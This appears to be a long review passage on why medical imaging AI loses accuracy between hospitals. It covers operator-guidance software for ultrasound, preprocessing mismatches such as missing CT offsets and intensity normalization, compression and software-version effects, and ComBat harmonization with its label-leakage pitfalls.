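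Standardising what the operator does may help as much as standardising the machine. In *Evaluating deep learning approaches for AI-assisted lung ultrasound diagnosis*, Muñoz, Han and colleagues (2025) tested two models that score lung damage from COVID-19. On 113 examinations from three scanners with varying settings, the models came within 10 points of the experts' total score in 84% and 88% of cases. On 59 examinations from a single scanner, with fixed settings and probe positions, both models came that close in more than 95% of cases. However, the maximum score in the second group was lower (36 instead of 42), which makes a 10-point margin easier to meet, and one of the models had trained on images from 27 of the 30 patients in that group.

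For some tasks, AI seems to stay accurate when the ultrasound machine changes. *An artificial intelligence platform for automated measurement and count estimation* reports F1 scores of 88 to 91 out of 100 for finding ovarian follicles on five machines, though two supplied only about 20 scans each. Follicles are dark, fluid-filled and fairly round, so they stand out from the surrounding tissue more clearly than many other structures.

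### Software that coaches the operator

Guidance software is designed to reduce differences between operators during the scan. A network analyses the live image and shows the operator how to move the probe towards a standard view. Many systems also have a quality gate, which records a clip automatically once the image is good enough.

*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program, HeartFocus, with a handheld probe. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients. They then scanned 240 patients in Bordeaux and New York, and experts scanned the same patients without guidance. Five cardiologists reviewed the recordings without knowing who had made them. They judged all the nurses' examinations good enough to assess the size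 and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle and the presence of fluid around the heart.

Individual views were less reliable. The nurses obtained 90% of the 2,400 planned views at diagnostic quality, compared with 99% for the experts. The gap was widest for the inferior vena cava, a large vein below the heart, where the nurses reached 78% and the experts 98%. DESKi, the maker of HeartFocus, funded the study and employed four of its authors. The study also had no comparison group of nurses scanning without guidance, so it can't show how much of the nurses' success was due to the software.

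Two small studies compared scans with and without AI help. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 novices and 10 emergency medicine residents. The help improved one standard heart view for the residents but not the novices. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* reports that AI help increased novices' median time for an abdominal view from 53 to 85 seconds without improving quality. Both studies measured the immediate effect of turning on the help, whereas Trost's nurses had practised with it. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* cites randomised trials in which guidance made novices faster or improved their heart images, so training with the software may be important.

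Results can be much worse outside large hospitals. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier trial of Caption Guidance with a similar design, involving eight nurses and 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the left ventricle. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) gave the same company's software to ten nurses, doctors and health workers in rural Australia, and 81 of their 181 patients (45%) had a complete study. This standard was stricter, since at least half the views from each of two positions on the chest had to be usable. But the operators also had particular trouble with views from near the tip of the heart, which were adequate in 55% of patients, compared with 72% for views from beside the breastbone.

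Operators' later scans were more often complete than their first ten, and doctors did better than other operators. Neither difference remained significant once Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between individual operators. Only two operators were doctors, and they performed 61% of the scans, so the study can't separate the effects of practice and profession from personal skill.

### Patients left without a reading

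A quality gate improves the images that reach the AI but leaves some patients without a result. In Trost's trial, the gate automatically recorded about two thirds of the planned views, and 99.7% of those clips were of diagnostic quality. For the remaining views, the nurses could save the best clip so far or record one manually.

| How the nurses recorded the clip | Share of clips | Diagnostic quality |
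|---|---|---|
| Automatically, after passing the gate | 67.4% | 99.7% |
| Best clip so far | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| Manually | 11.3% | 40.5% |

If the software had accepted only automatic recordings, a third of the planned views would have been missing, including about 580 that the cardiologists could use. A less strict criterion would keep more of those usable views but also accept more bad ones.

Wright and colleagues found that larger people and those with high blood pressure were less likely to have a complete study. A clinic that counts only readable scans could therefore report good accuracy even though the software fails more often for these patients.

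*Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) compared handheld and cart scans of 867 people with suspected heart failure in Glasgow. The same accredited sonographer scanned each person with both a Philips handheld and a GE cart machine. A commercial program, Us2.ai, then calculated the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. It produced a result for 77% of the cart scans but only 61% of the handheld scans. Human readers produced one for 77% of the cart scans and 76% of the handheld scans, so the program failed on many handheld scans that a person could measure. The handheld scan always came first, so the sonographers may have found better views the second time.

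When the program did give a handheld result, its ejection fractions differed from the human readings of the cart scans no more than those readings differed from each other. Its accuracy for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less was 93%, counting only the 445 people who had both an AI result and a clinical measurement. The published rates imply that 31 of them had a low ejection fraction, and that the program found 19 and missed 12. It also raised 19 false alarms, for a total of 31 errors, the same number as if it had called everyone normal.

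In the whole study, clinicians measured a low ejection fraction in 41 people. By the same arithmetic, the handheld and the program found 19 (46%), missed 12 and gave no result for 10. The AUC was 0.96, so a higher cutoff would probably find some of the 12 who were missed. The 10 without a result would still need a scan on a cart machine.

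## Software steps between the scanner and the model

A model can fail at a new hospital even when the scanner, settings and patients all match its training data, because other software processes the image after the scanner stores it. This software selects which images to analyse, decodes them, converts them to a standard scale and grid, removes what the model doesn't need and normalizes the brightness. Developers set these steps during training, but a hospital may have to reproduce them with its own archive and conversion programs.

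Mistakes in these steps usually go unnoticed. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, so it turns any array of the right size into a score. Its last step usually puts that score between 0 and 1, so the score for a badly prepared image looks normal. Because scores vary between patients, a single wrong one doesn't stand out. The developer's own tests miss the mistake because they use correctly prepared images.

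### Choosing and decoding the files

One CT examination often contains several series, and the software has to pick the right one. If it picks the sharp-kernel series, nodule software may mistake solid nodules for calcified ones, as Mao's study found. The files within a series can also be inconsistent. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) describes series in which every DICOM file was valid on its own but key header fields differed from file to file. A program that uses those fields to group or sort slices could lose some or put them in the wrong order.

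The software then has to interpret the stored pixel values. In some radiographs, the header's Photometric Interpretation field is MONOCHROME1, which means that high values are dark instead of bright. A program that ignores this field produces a negative of the image. *MIRROR* (2026), which presents an AI reporting system, warns that nothing alerts the developer when this happens.

Brightness scaling can also depend on the header. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, researchers scaled radiographs for CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, using the display window from the header if there was one. Otherwise, they scaled brightness between the image's darkest and brightest pixels. With the second method, one very bright marker can darken everything else, so leaving the two header fields that define the window empty could change what the network receives.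 The paper also gives the window as the centre plus or minus half the centre, whereas DICOM uses half the width. This may only be a typing error, but code with the same mistake would run normally.

### A missing offset

A CT file gives a slope and an intercept for converting its stored numbers to Hounsfield units:

HU = slope × stored value + intercept

A CT file with a rescale slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024 stores soft tissue at 40 Hounsfield units (HU) as 1,064. Suppose a model clips values to between −1,000 and 400, then rescales them from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If a hospital's pipeline omits the intercept, 1,064 is clipped to 400 and the soft tissue becomes 1 instead of about 0.74.

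| Tissue | True value (HU) | Value without the offset | Correct brightness | Brightness without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air outside the body | −1,000 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Lung | −850 | 174 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Hazy nodule | −600 | 424 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Fat | −100 | 924 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Soft tissue or solid nodule | 40 | 1,064 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Bone | 700 | 1,724 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every value above −624 HU becomes the same white, so a liver tumour disappears. A solid lung nodule is still brighter than its surroundings, but with a quarter of the usual contrast. A nodule detector might therefore find some nodules and miss others, as it would on a difficult scan. It might also classify hazy nodules as solid, because both are equally white.

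A radiologist would probably not notice the problem, because the viewing software applies the offset correctly, so the scan looks normal on the screen. Subtracting 1,024 from every scan is not a safe fix, because some files have a different intercept.

### Orientation and voxel size

DICOM's left–right axis points towards the patient's left, while many research programs use one that points to the right. A pipeline that ignores the difference can give the model a mirror image, and the model may then report a stroke on the wrong side. However, *The LUMirage* (2025) found no significant loss of performance when a network that aligns brain scans received images in a different orientation, although it describes such networks as generally sensitive to preprocessing. The two halves of the brain are nearly symmetrical, so this result may not apply to the chest or abdomen.

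Resampling gives every image the same voxel size. If a model was trained on images with 1 mm voxels, the 7 mm nodules in its training data were seven voxels wide. Without resampling, a 7 mm nodule in an image with 0.7 mm voxels is ten voxels wide and looks to the model like a 10 mm one. *Conversion of dicom image format to jpeg or png or bmp*, a discussion on the ITK imaging toolkit's forum, warns that converting scans to ordinary picture formats discards the voxel spacing, slice order and axis directions.

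Resizing can also distort shapes. In the squashed handheld ultrasound images that Gao and colleagues tested, every fetal head measured too small. Padding the images instead preserved their proportions and cut the same trained networks' average error by about two thirds, to 16.59 mm. The five networks also agreed much better with one another.

The effect of these choices depends on the task. *CT-PrepAgent* (2026) tests software that selects the voxel spacing, intensity range and cropping for a CT dataset. On AMOS, a collection of abdominal scans, the software's choices gave Dice scores 0.062 and 0.050 higher than two public baselines, but no clear gain over a third. On bone and lung datasets, they gave no clear improvement over any of the three baselines.

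### Skull stripping and bias-field correction

Many brain MRI pipelines remove the skull, eyes and scalp, a step called skull stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to separate scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people. Average accuracy was 71% with the whole head and 82% with the skull removed. When the team reduced the stripped images to pure black and white, which destroyed the texture and left mainly shapes, accuracy was still 78–82%. Maps of the regions with the most influence on the networks highlighted the edge of the brain.

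Tinauer and colleagues call this shortcut learning, which may be too harsh because Alzheimer's disease itself shrinks the brain and changes its outline. But the result suggests that a prediction can depend on exactly where the stripping program cuts. The cut can vary with the scanner. In *Standardization of brain MR images across machines and protocols*, it differed between 1.5- and 3-tesla images, so the researchers kept only the area common to both.

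A hospital may be unable to get the original program. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* compared models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. The skull-stripping program recommended for one model was unavailable, so the researchers tried substitutes and chose the one that gave the smallest errors. They could measure those errors because they knew everyone's true age, but a hospital installing a diagnostic model often has no correct diagnoses to check against.

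If a hospital skips bias-field correction, the uneven brightness from the receiver coils stays in the image. Normalizing the whole image afterwards doesn't remove it, because normalization makes the same adjustment everywhere.

### Z-scores, histogram matching and WhiteStripe

Z-score normalization depends on which voxels are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. *Weakly Supervised MRI-Based Classification of Alzheimer’s Disease Using Clinical Pseudo-Labels* calculated both over the whole scan before removing the parts outside the brain, so the amount of air around the head affected the normalized values.

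Suppose the head has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, with white matter at 120, grey matter at 85 and the surrounding air at 0. If the head fills half the image, the overall mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 52, which gives white matter a z-score of (120 − 50) / 52 = 1.35. If another hospital uses a larger field of view and the head fills only a quarter of the image, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 44. White matter then has a z-score of 2.14, and grey matter has 1.35, the same as white matter at the first hospital.

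Calculating the z-score from the brain alone solves that problem, but disease can still distort it. In a brain with a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a tiny lesion with a brightness of 180 has a z-score of 4.0. If equally bright lesions fill 5% of the brain, they raise the mean to 104 and the standard deviation to 26. Each lesion's z-score is then only 2.9, so the lesions look less abnormal in the sicker patient.

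Nyúl and Udupa's version of histogram matching calculates the average brightness of landmarks, such as percentiles, in the training images. It then stretches or squeezes each new image's brightness scale until its landmarks have those values. This can correct differences that affect dark and bright tissue unequally, which a z-score can't. But it assumes that every brain contains a similar mix of tissue. If lesions fill the brightest 5% of a brain, the method gives them roughly the brightness of the brightest 5% of the training brains, which may be healthy tissue. Even in healthy tissue, the correction can be uneven. In *Intensity standardisation of 7T MR images for intensity-based segmentation*, it made white matter more consistent between images and grey matter less consistent.

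WhiteStripe uses only healthy white matter as its reference. According to *MR Intensity Normalization Methods Impact Sequence Specific Radiomics Prognostic Model Performance*, the method finds the white matter peak in the image's histogram and defines the "white stripe" as the values within five percentiles on either side. It then subtracts the peak value from every voxel and divides by the standard deviation within the stripe. Lesions and surrounding air barely affect the result as long as the method finds the right peak. But it works only for the brain, and like the z-score it can't correct a change in contrast between grey and white matter.

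The choice between normalization methods may matter less than these examples suggest. *A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation* (Mills, Conaghan and Relton, 2026) compared seven methods for networks that outline the menisci, the pads of cartilage in the knee. Dice scores were about 89% on test images from the training source and between 78.3% and 79.1% on images from Stanford. Histogram matching made the brightness of the two datasets much more alike than z-scoring did, but this did little to improve the outlines. It scored highest on the Stanford images, though its lead over z-scoring was not statistically significant. The protocols, patients and people who drew the reference outlines all differed between the datasets, and normalization can't remove most of those differences.

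Mills and colleagues trained a separate network for each normalization method and prepared its test images the same way as its training images. Their results therefore show that several methods work about equally well when used consistently. They did not test what happens when a hospital normalizes its images differently from the developer, which could do much more harm than the choice of method.

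### Format conversion and compression

In a study of pathology slides, AI detected the changes made by DICOM conversion with up to 99.5% accuracy. Electronic Specifier's *Overcoming 5 technical challenges of AI in medical imaging* gives this figure just after discussing GE and Siemens MRI scanners. It also reports that the changes skewed diagnoses, but the study's findings on diagnosis were much milder.

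Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025, *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*) used two programs to convert slides from a scanner manufacturer's own format to DICOM. Both programs had to decompress and recompress the images, which changed the pixels slightly. People saw no difference, but Mayer and colleagues report that networks trained to tell the original images from the converted ones were up to 99.5% accurate.

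The team also tested networks that distinguish cancer from healthy tissue, in 64 combinations of model, training data and resolution. Conversion made a statistically significant difference in only five, and some of those were improvements. In the worst case, a model trained on a small set of bladder slides lost about 4% of its accuracy, and its AUC fell by 0.07. Evidently, a network can detect a change that hardly affects diagnosis. Mayer and colleagues still advise hospitals to re-evaluate their AI on converted slides or run it before conversion.

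The program that saved the slides at a higher JPEG quality changed the results more often than the one that reused the original setting. Mayer's team suspects that matching the original compression is safer than choosing a higher quality, but has not tested this directly.

Strong compression can make software miss disease. Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, ran a commercial program on chest radiographs of 335 patients who had surgery for lung nodules. The program found the nodule in 188 patients when the images were uncompressed, 184 when the files were compressed to a tenth of their original size and 175 when they were compressed to a fiftieth. Only the drop at the strongest compression was statistically significant. The false-positive rate also fell, from 13% to 10%, so strong compression had partly the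 same effect as raising the decision threshold.

### New versions of the same software

Updating a measurement program can change its results on old scans. Haddad, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multisite test–retest reliability and compatibility of brain metrics derived from FreeSurfer*, ran three versions of FreeSurfer, a widely used program for measuring brain structures, on the same images. Switching from version 5.3 to 7.1 altered the measured volume of the pallidum, a structure involved in movement, far more than scanning the person again did. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.34 between those two versions but above 0.86 between repeat scans within each version.

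Version 7.1 was probably better than version 5.3. In a separate set of 106 people, reviewers rejected the outline of the left pallidum in 18.9% of cases with version 5.3 and 0.9% with version 7.1. But even a better version can produce measurements that are incompatible with a cutoff set using the old one. Changing versions can also change research findings. In the same 106 people, cortical thickness was significantly related to age in 43 regions with version 5.3 and 29 with version 7.1.

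A more recent comparison, *Variability in Volumetric Measures Between Different Versions of FreeSurfer* (Rizzo, Shimony and colleagues, 2025), also found differences. The offsets between versions 5.3 and 7.4 were larger than the variation between two scans in one session, although the study included only 18 people.

A new version of FreeSurfer can also affect an AI model that uses its measurements. *Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI* tested a model that predicts age from FreeSurfer's output, using R², the share of the variation in age that the predictions explain. On one set of scans, R² was 0.29 with version 8.0.0 but −0.01 with version 7.4.0, which is no better than guessing the average age for everyone. With a different FreeSurfer command, intended for clinical scans, R² was 0.56 with version 7.4.0 and 0.54 with version 8.0.0. A hospital would have to match both the version and the command.

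### The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative

Programs that calculate radiomic features used to give different results even for identical images. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) brought together 25 research teams to agree on definitions and reference values for 169 features. *The ImSURE phantoms* describes the two test images the teams used. One is a small artificial image that needs no preprocessing. The other is a chest CT of a patient with lung cancer, which the teams processed in five specified ways.

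Agreement between the teams was weak at first. *Integrating radiomics into holomics for personalised oncology* notes that they often had to discuss a feature, correct their code and try again several times. By the end, according to Zhao, agreement was strong or better for 95.1% of the values calculated without preprocessing and 90.6% of those calculated with it.

IBSI defines the preprocessing options but leaves researchers to choose between them, so two studies can both follow IBSI and get different feature values from the same tumour. To compute texture features, for example, software first sorts voxel values into bins. If a tumour's values run from −50 to 150 HU, 32 bins are each 6.25 HU wide. One calcified voxel at 950 HU stretches the range to 1,000 HU and widens each bin to about 31 HU, which hides much of the tumour's texture. Bins with a fixed width avoid this problem on CT, but on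 ordinary MRI a fixed width has no consistent meaning.

The agreement also doesn't make scanners produce the same image. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)* explains that the initiative covers calculations and leaves scanning and reconstruction to other groups, such as the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance. It adds that complex texture features still vary more between programs than simple intensity and shape features do.

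### Checking the pipeline

A developer can apply IBSI's approach to a whole AI product by supplying reference images with known outputs. The hospital sends these images through its own archive, converter and preprocessing, then compares the results with the developer's. Sending them straight to the AI server would miss any fault in the archive. The developer should also supply the exact array of numbers that the model ought to receive, because two different inputs can produce the same final score. Hospitals need a reference image for each type of file they use, since a missing offset or inverted image may affect only one scanner's files.

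Simple range checks can run on every patient. The air around the body should be close to −1,000 HU on CT, so a value of 24 there would reveal the missing offset. Checks should look at the pixels as well as the header, which may be out of date. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a check for pairs of CT series from the same examination. The check compares how far the image data extend and how brightness varies along the body, and rejects the pair if the two series differ by more than 3%.

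Developers can prevent many mismatches by packaging the preprocessing software with the model and locking the version of every component. The hospital should still rerun the reference images after any change to its archive or converter, because those are outside the package.

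## ComBat: statistical correction of measurements

Even when the software works correctly, measurements can differ between scanners. ComBat, short for "combining batches", removes each site's offset and scale from measured features, such as the thickness of a brain region, without changing the images.

W. Evan Johnson, Cheng Li and Ariel Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 for gene-expression data, which show how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. Laboratories process samples in batches, and the results vary with the laboratory, its tools and its technicians. Jean-Philippe Fortin and colleagues treated imaging sites as batches, applying ComBat to diffusion MRI in 2017 and to cortical thickness in 2018. Fanny Orlhac's team used it in 2018 for radiomic features from PET, a type of scan that shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. ComBat had more than 8,000 citations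 by March 2025, according to *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (Jodoin, Edde and colleagues, 2025).

### The model

ComBat assumes that each measurement Y is the sum of four parts:

Y = α + Xβ + γ(site) + δ(site) × ε

- α is the feature's baseline value across all sites.
- X contains the person's known characteristics, or covariates, which are usually age and sex. β is the amount by which the feature changes with each of them.
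- γ(site) is the site's offset.
- ε is the person's own deviation from the value expected for their age and sex. δ(site) is the site's scale, so a δ of 1.2 means that deviations at that site are 20% larger than usual.

ComBat first estimates α and β from everyone's data and calculates σ, the typical size of the deviations. It then expresses each measurement as a number of standard deviations from the expected value:

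z = (Y − α − Xβ) / σ

The mean and standard deviation of z at a site give first estimates of its offset and scale. After adjusting these estimates to γ* and δ*, ComBat calculates the corrected value:

corrected Y = α + Xβ + σ × (z − γ*) / δ*

Suppose the expected cortical thickness for a 70-year-old woman is 2.50 mm, σ is 0.10 mm, and her scan gives 2.68 mm. Her z is 1.8. If her site has an offset of 1.0 and a scale of 1.25, her corrected thickness is 2.50 + 0.10 × (1.8 − 1.0) / 1.25 = 2.56 mm. Her cortex is still thicker than expected, but by 0.06 mm instead of 0.18 mm.

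### How small sites borrow from other features

A site with five patients gives a poor estimate of its own offset, because one unusual patient can change the mean a lot. ComBat steadies the estimate with a technique called empirical Bayes, which uses the site's other features as a guide. If most brain regions measure about half a standard deviation too thick at a site, the offset for any one region is probably close to that too. The adjusted offset is a weighted average:

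γ* = (n × τ² × γ̂ + δ² × μ) / (n × τ² + δ²)

Here n is the number of people at the site and γ̂ is the feature's mean z there. μ and τ² are the mean and variance of γ̂ across all the site's features, and δ² is the variance of z for this feature.

Suppose γ̂ is 1.1, μ is 0.5, τ² is 0.04 and δ² is 1. With five people, the feature's own mean gets a weight of 0.2 / 1.2 = 17%, so γ* is 0.60. With 100 people, the weight is 80% and γ* is 0.98. ComBat adjusts the scale similarly, pulling it towards the site's typical scale. Jodoin and colleagues found that this pull stays too strong as the number of people at a site grows, so a typical scale that doesn't suit the feature can distort the result even with more than 100 people.

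Borrowing information across features works only if the site affects them in similar ways. If a scanner really shifts one region by 1.1 and the others by 0.5, a correction of 0.60 leaves nearly half of that region's shift in place. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues therefore corrected cortical thickness separately from fractal dimension, a measure of how intricately the cortex folds, in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* (2024).

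### Variants

Ordinary ComBat moves all the sites to a common average that may match none of them. Da-ano, Masson and colleagues (2020), in *Performance comparison of modified ComBat for harmonization of radiomic features*, warn that this can produce impossible values, such as negative volumes. The M-ComBat variant leaves one reference site unchanged and moves the others to match it. Pairwise-ComBat, the version Jodoin's team uses, matches each site to the reference separately, so adding a hospital doesn't change the corrected values at the earlier ones. In ordinary ComBat, every new site shifts the common average.

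Scans can also differ in several settings at once, while ComBat corrects for one grouping at a time. In *Resampling and harmonization for mitigation of heterogeneity in image parameters*, Singh, Horng and colleagues (2022) applied nested ComBat, which corrects for one setting after another, to lung cancer CT. The settings included the reconstruction kernel, slice thickness, pixel spacing and contrast agent. The team kept the version with the fewest remaining differences and discarded any features that still differed.

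Da-ano's team faced a harder case with 98 throat cancer patients, whose CT settings would have required at least 15 groups. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the patients into two groups by the similarity of their radiomic features. Such groups could reflect differences between tumours instead of scanners. The share of patients who did not respond to chemotherapy was almost the same in both groups (16% and 15%), which is some evidence against this, but the tumours could still have differed in other ways.

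ComBat-GAM replaces the straight-line effect of age with a smooth curve, because the brain doesn't change at a constant rate from childhood to old age. Longitudinal ComBat is for studies that scan the same people repeatedly. It adds a term for each person, because scans of the same brain are more alike than scans of different brains.

### When sites have different patients

ComBat attributes any difference between sites to the site itself unless its covariates explain it. This goes wrong when one site has more disease than another. Suppose a feature averages 10 in healthy people and 12 in ill people, and the scanners have no effect at all. Two sites have the same number of patients, but 80% of those at site A are ill and only 20% of those at site B.

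| | Site A | Site B | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before correction | 11.6 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Healthy people, before | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ill people, before | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Everyone, after correction | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Healthy people, after | 9.4 | 10.6 | 10.36 |
| Ill people, after | 11.4 | 12.6 | 11.64 |

Without disease as a covariate, ComBat treats the difference between the site averages, 11.6 and 10.4, as a scanner effect. It lowers every measurement at site A by 0.6 and raises every measurement at site B by 0.6. The difference between ill and healthy people in the pooled data shrinks from 2 to 1.28. If the values in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.79. The site averages would then match exactly, so checking them would suggest that the correction had worked.

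Adding disease to X solves the problem in this example. Within each site, ill people score 2 higher than healthy people, so ComBat estimates β as 2. The different shares of ill people then explain the whole gap between the sites, so ComBat leaves the scores unchanged. But if everyone at site A were ill and everyone at site B healthy, no statistical method could separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner.

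### When the correction uses the diagnosis

Preserving the effect of disease in this way causes the opposite error when the aim is to predict the disease. The corrected value contains the term Xβ, so ComBat requires a patient's diagnosis before it can correct that patient's measurement. Researchers can supply the diagnosis of every test patient in a study, but a hospital doesn't yet have a new patient's diagnosis, because the software is meant to predict it.

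This leak can make a test look better than it should. Suppose ill people again average 12 and healthy people 10, but one site's measurements are twice as noisy as usual, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The AUC there is 0.76. If ComBat is given the diagnoses, it halves each person's distance from the average of their own group. The averages stay at 12 and 10, but the standard deviation falls to 1 and the AUC rises to 0.92. This improvement comes entirely from the diagnoses. Without them, ComBat would halve the distance between the groups along with the noise, and the AUC would stay at 0.76.

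If the site's scale is 1, the diagnosis cancels out of the formula, and ComBat shifts a given measurement by the same amount for everyone at the site. Test patients' diagnoses can still influence ComBat's estimates if it was fitted on their data.

Singh's team protected two outcomes, death and cancer progression, when harmonizing features for models that predict survival. After correction for voxel spacing, their lung cancer models performed similarly on thin-slice and thick-slice scans (0.62 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing). Those scores may be too optimistic for new patients, because the correction used outcomes that aren't yet known for them.

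### Testing the leak

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured both errors. They used MRI data to predict age, sex, and dementia or mild cognitive impairment. For each task they built one dataset with balanced sites and one with very unbalanced sites. In the unbalanced dementia data, for example, one site had 100 patients and 10 controls, and the other had the reverse. They applied ComBat-GAM with and without protecting the label, such as age or diagnosis, that the model had to predict.

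| Method | Age error, unbalanced sites (years) | Age error, balanced sites (years) | Dementia AUC, unbalanced sites | Dementia AUC, balanced sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonization | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Label not protected | 15.9 | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Label protected, fitted on all data | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Label protected, fitted on training data | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
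| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

When sites were unbalanced, harmonizing without protecting the label removed most of the useful signal. The age model predicted roughly the average age for everyone, and the AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.97 to 0.70. Protecting the label appeared to improve the age and dementia predictions, but only because it used the test subjects' true ages and diagnoses. When sites were balanced, no form of harmonization clearly helped.

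PrettYharmonize is the team's method for avoiding the leak. It corrects each test person's data once for each possible answer (as if the person were ill, then as if healthy). A model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model combines the predictions.

This method never uses the true label, but its gains may not come from better analysis of the scans. In the unbalanced age data, each site covered a separate age band, such as 19–26 or 61–79. Judging by the spread of ages within the sites, guessing the average age at each person's site without looking at the scan would give an error of about 3.5 years, which is smaller than any error in the table. Similarly, labelling everyone at the first dementia site ill and everyone at the second healthy would give an AUC of 0.91. Any method that retains some site information can therefore do well on these data, but the advantage would disappear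 at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

A newer method is designed to prevent this kind of inflation. In *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*, Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing ways of combining harmonization with machine learning leak data, leave site effects in place or weaken real biological associations. Their method, MIRTH, uses multiple imputation, a standard technique for missing data, to fill in the test patients' unknown outcomes before correcting their measurements. They report high accuracy without inflated scores when the outcome is unbalanced across sites.

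### Harmonizing before splitting the data

A milder leak occurs when researchers harmonize the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets. Marzi's team compared this with estimating the correction from the training set alone, using data from 1,740 healthy people at 36 sites, with age and sex as covariates. The leak made age predictions look only slightly better. Across the whole age range, the error when predicting from cortical thickness was 7.35 years with the leak and 7.55 years without it.

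The leak had a larger effect on whether harmonization seemed to have worked. The team trained a classifier to identify each person's site in eight combinations of age group and feature type. The classifier did no better than chance in about half of them with the leak, but in only one without it. Harmonization still helped a good deal. In the full dataset, it lowered the classifier's balanced accuracy with cortical thickness from 0.28 to 0.07, where chance was about 0.03.

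In simulations with 36 sites of 25 people each, the leak pushed the classifier's performance below chance, to 0.010. This is probably because ComBat sets each site's overall average to zero. If the training people from a site lie slightly above zero, the test people from that site must lie slightly below it, and the classifier learns the wrong direction. The leak had less effect when the sites were larger.

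### How much data a site needs

Fortin's 2017 study recommended at least 20 people per site, and a later guide by Orlhac and colleagues found ComBat less reliable for PET with fewer than 30. Jodoin's team tested the effect of sample size more systematically, using diffusion MRI from 441 healthy adults in Cambridge. They kept 100 people as a reference site and altered the others' measurements in known ways to create an artificial second site. They fitted ComBat on some of the people in the second site and checked the correction on the rest.

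When fitted on fewer than eight people, the correction worked well for those people but failed on new ones. Results were reasonable with 16 to 32 people, the minimum the team recommends, and close to the best possible with 64. Real hospitals may need more, because the artificial site differed from the reference only in ways the researchers had chosen.

The correction also often failed at other ages when the people at the second site spanned only 10 or 20 years of age. Jodoin and colleagues recommend a span of at least 40 years or, if that is impossible, a reference group of matching age. They also advise against matching a mostly male site to a mostly female one.

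ComBat also assumes that β is the same everywhere, so that a feature changes with age at the same rate on every scanner. A scanner that inflates every measurement by 20% breaks this assumption, because it also makes the change with age 20% steeper. ComBat removes the average offset but leaves the steeper slope, so it overcorrects at one end of the age range and undercorrects at the other. It also misestimates the scale, because it treats part of the slope mismatch as extra noise. In the simulations, ComBat worked when the slope was 20% shallower than the reference but failed when it was 80% steeper. It also failed on real data from the US National Institute of Mental Health, where the slope differed from the Cambridge slope.

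### Fitting on healthy people only

Jodoin and colleagues recommend estimating the ComBat correction from healthy people and then applying it to patients. They tried this on data from a site with 100 healthy people and 52 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Fitting ComBat on everyone moved the patients' measurements into the normal range, while fitting it only on the healthy people preserved a visible difference between the two groups.

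This approach avoids both errors above. In the earlier example, healthy people average 10 at both sites, so ComBat would find no site effect and change nothing. It also doesn't need a new patient's diagnosis, because X contains only age and sex. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* (2023) likewise estimated the correction from participants without autism, but it warns that using the whole dataset to estimate the correction leaks information from the test set.

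However, many hospitals scan mostly people with symptoms and may not have 30 healthy volunteers. The approach also assumes that a scanner affects diseased and healthy tissue in the same way. It can't work for most tumour features, because healthy people have no tumour to measure.

### Vanishing site differences and better predictions

Studies often judge ComBat by whether site differences disappear, but that result depends partly on the statistical test and the size of the dataset. In Da-ano's study, 98% of radiomic features from 197 cervical cancer patients differed significantly between hospitals before harmonization, and none did afterwards. *Multivariate testing and effect size measures for batch effect evaluation* (Horng, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports on a much larger set of mammograms from three American centres. In that set, 99.6% of features differed by centre and year before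 ComBat, and 95.7% still did afterwards.

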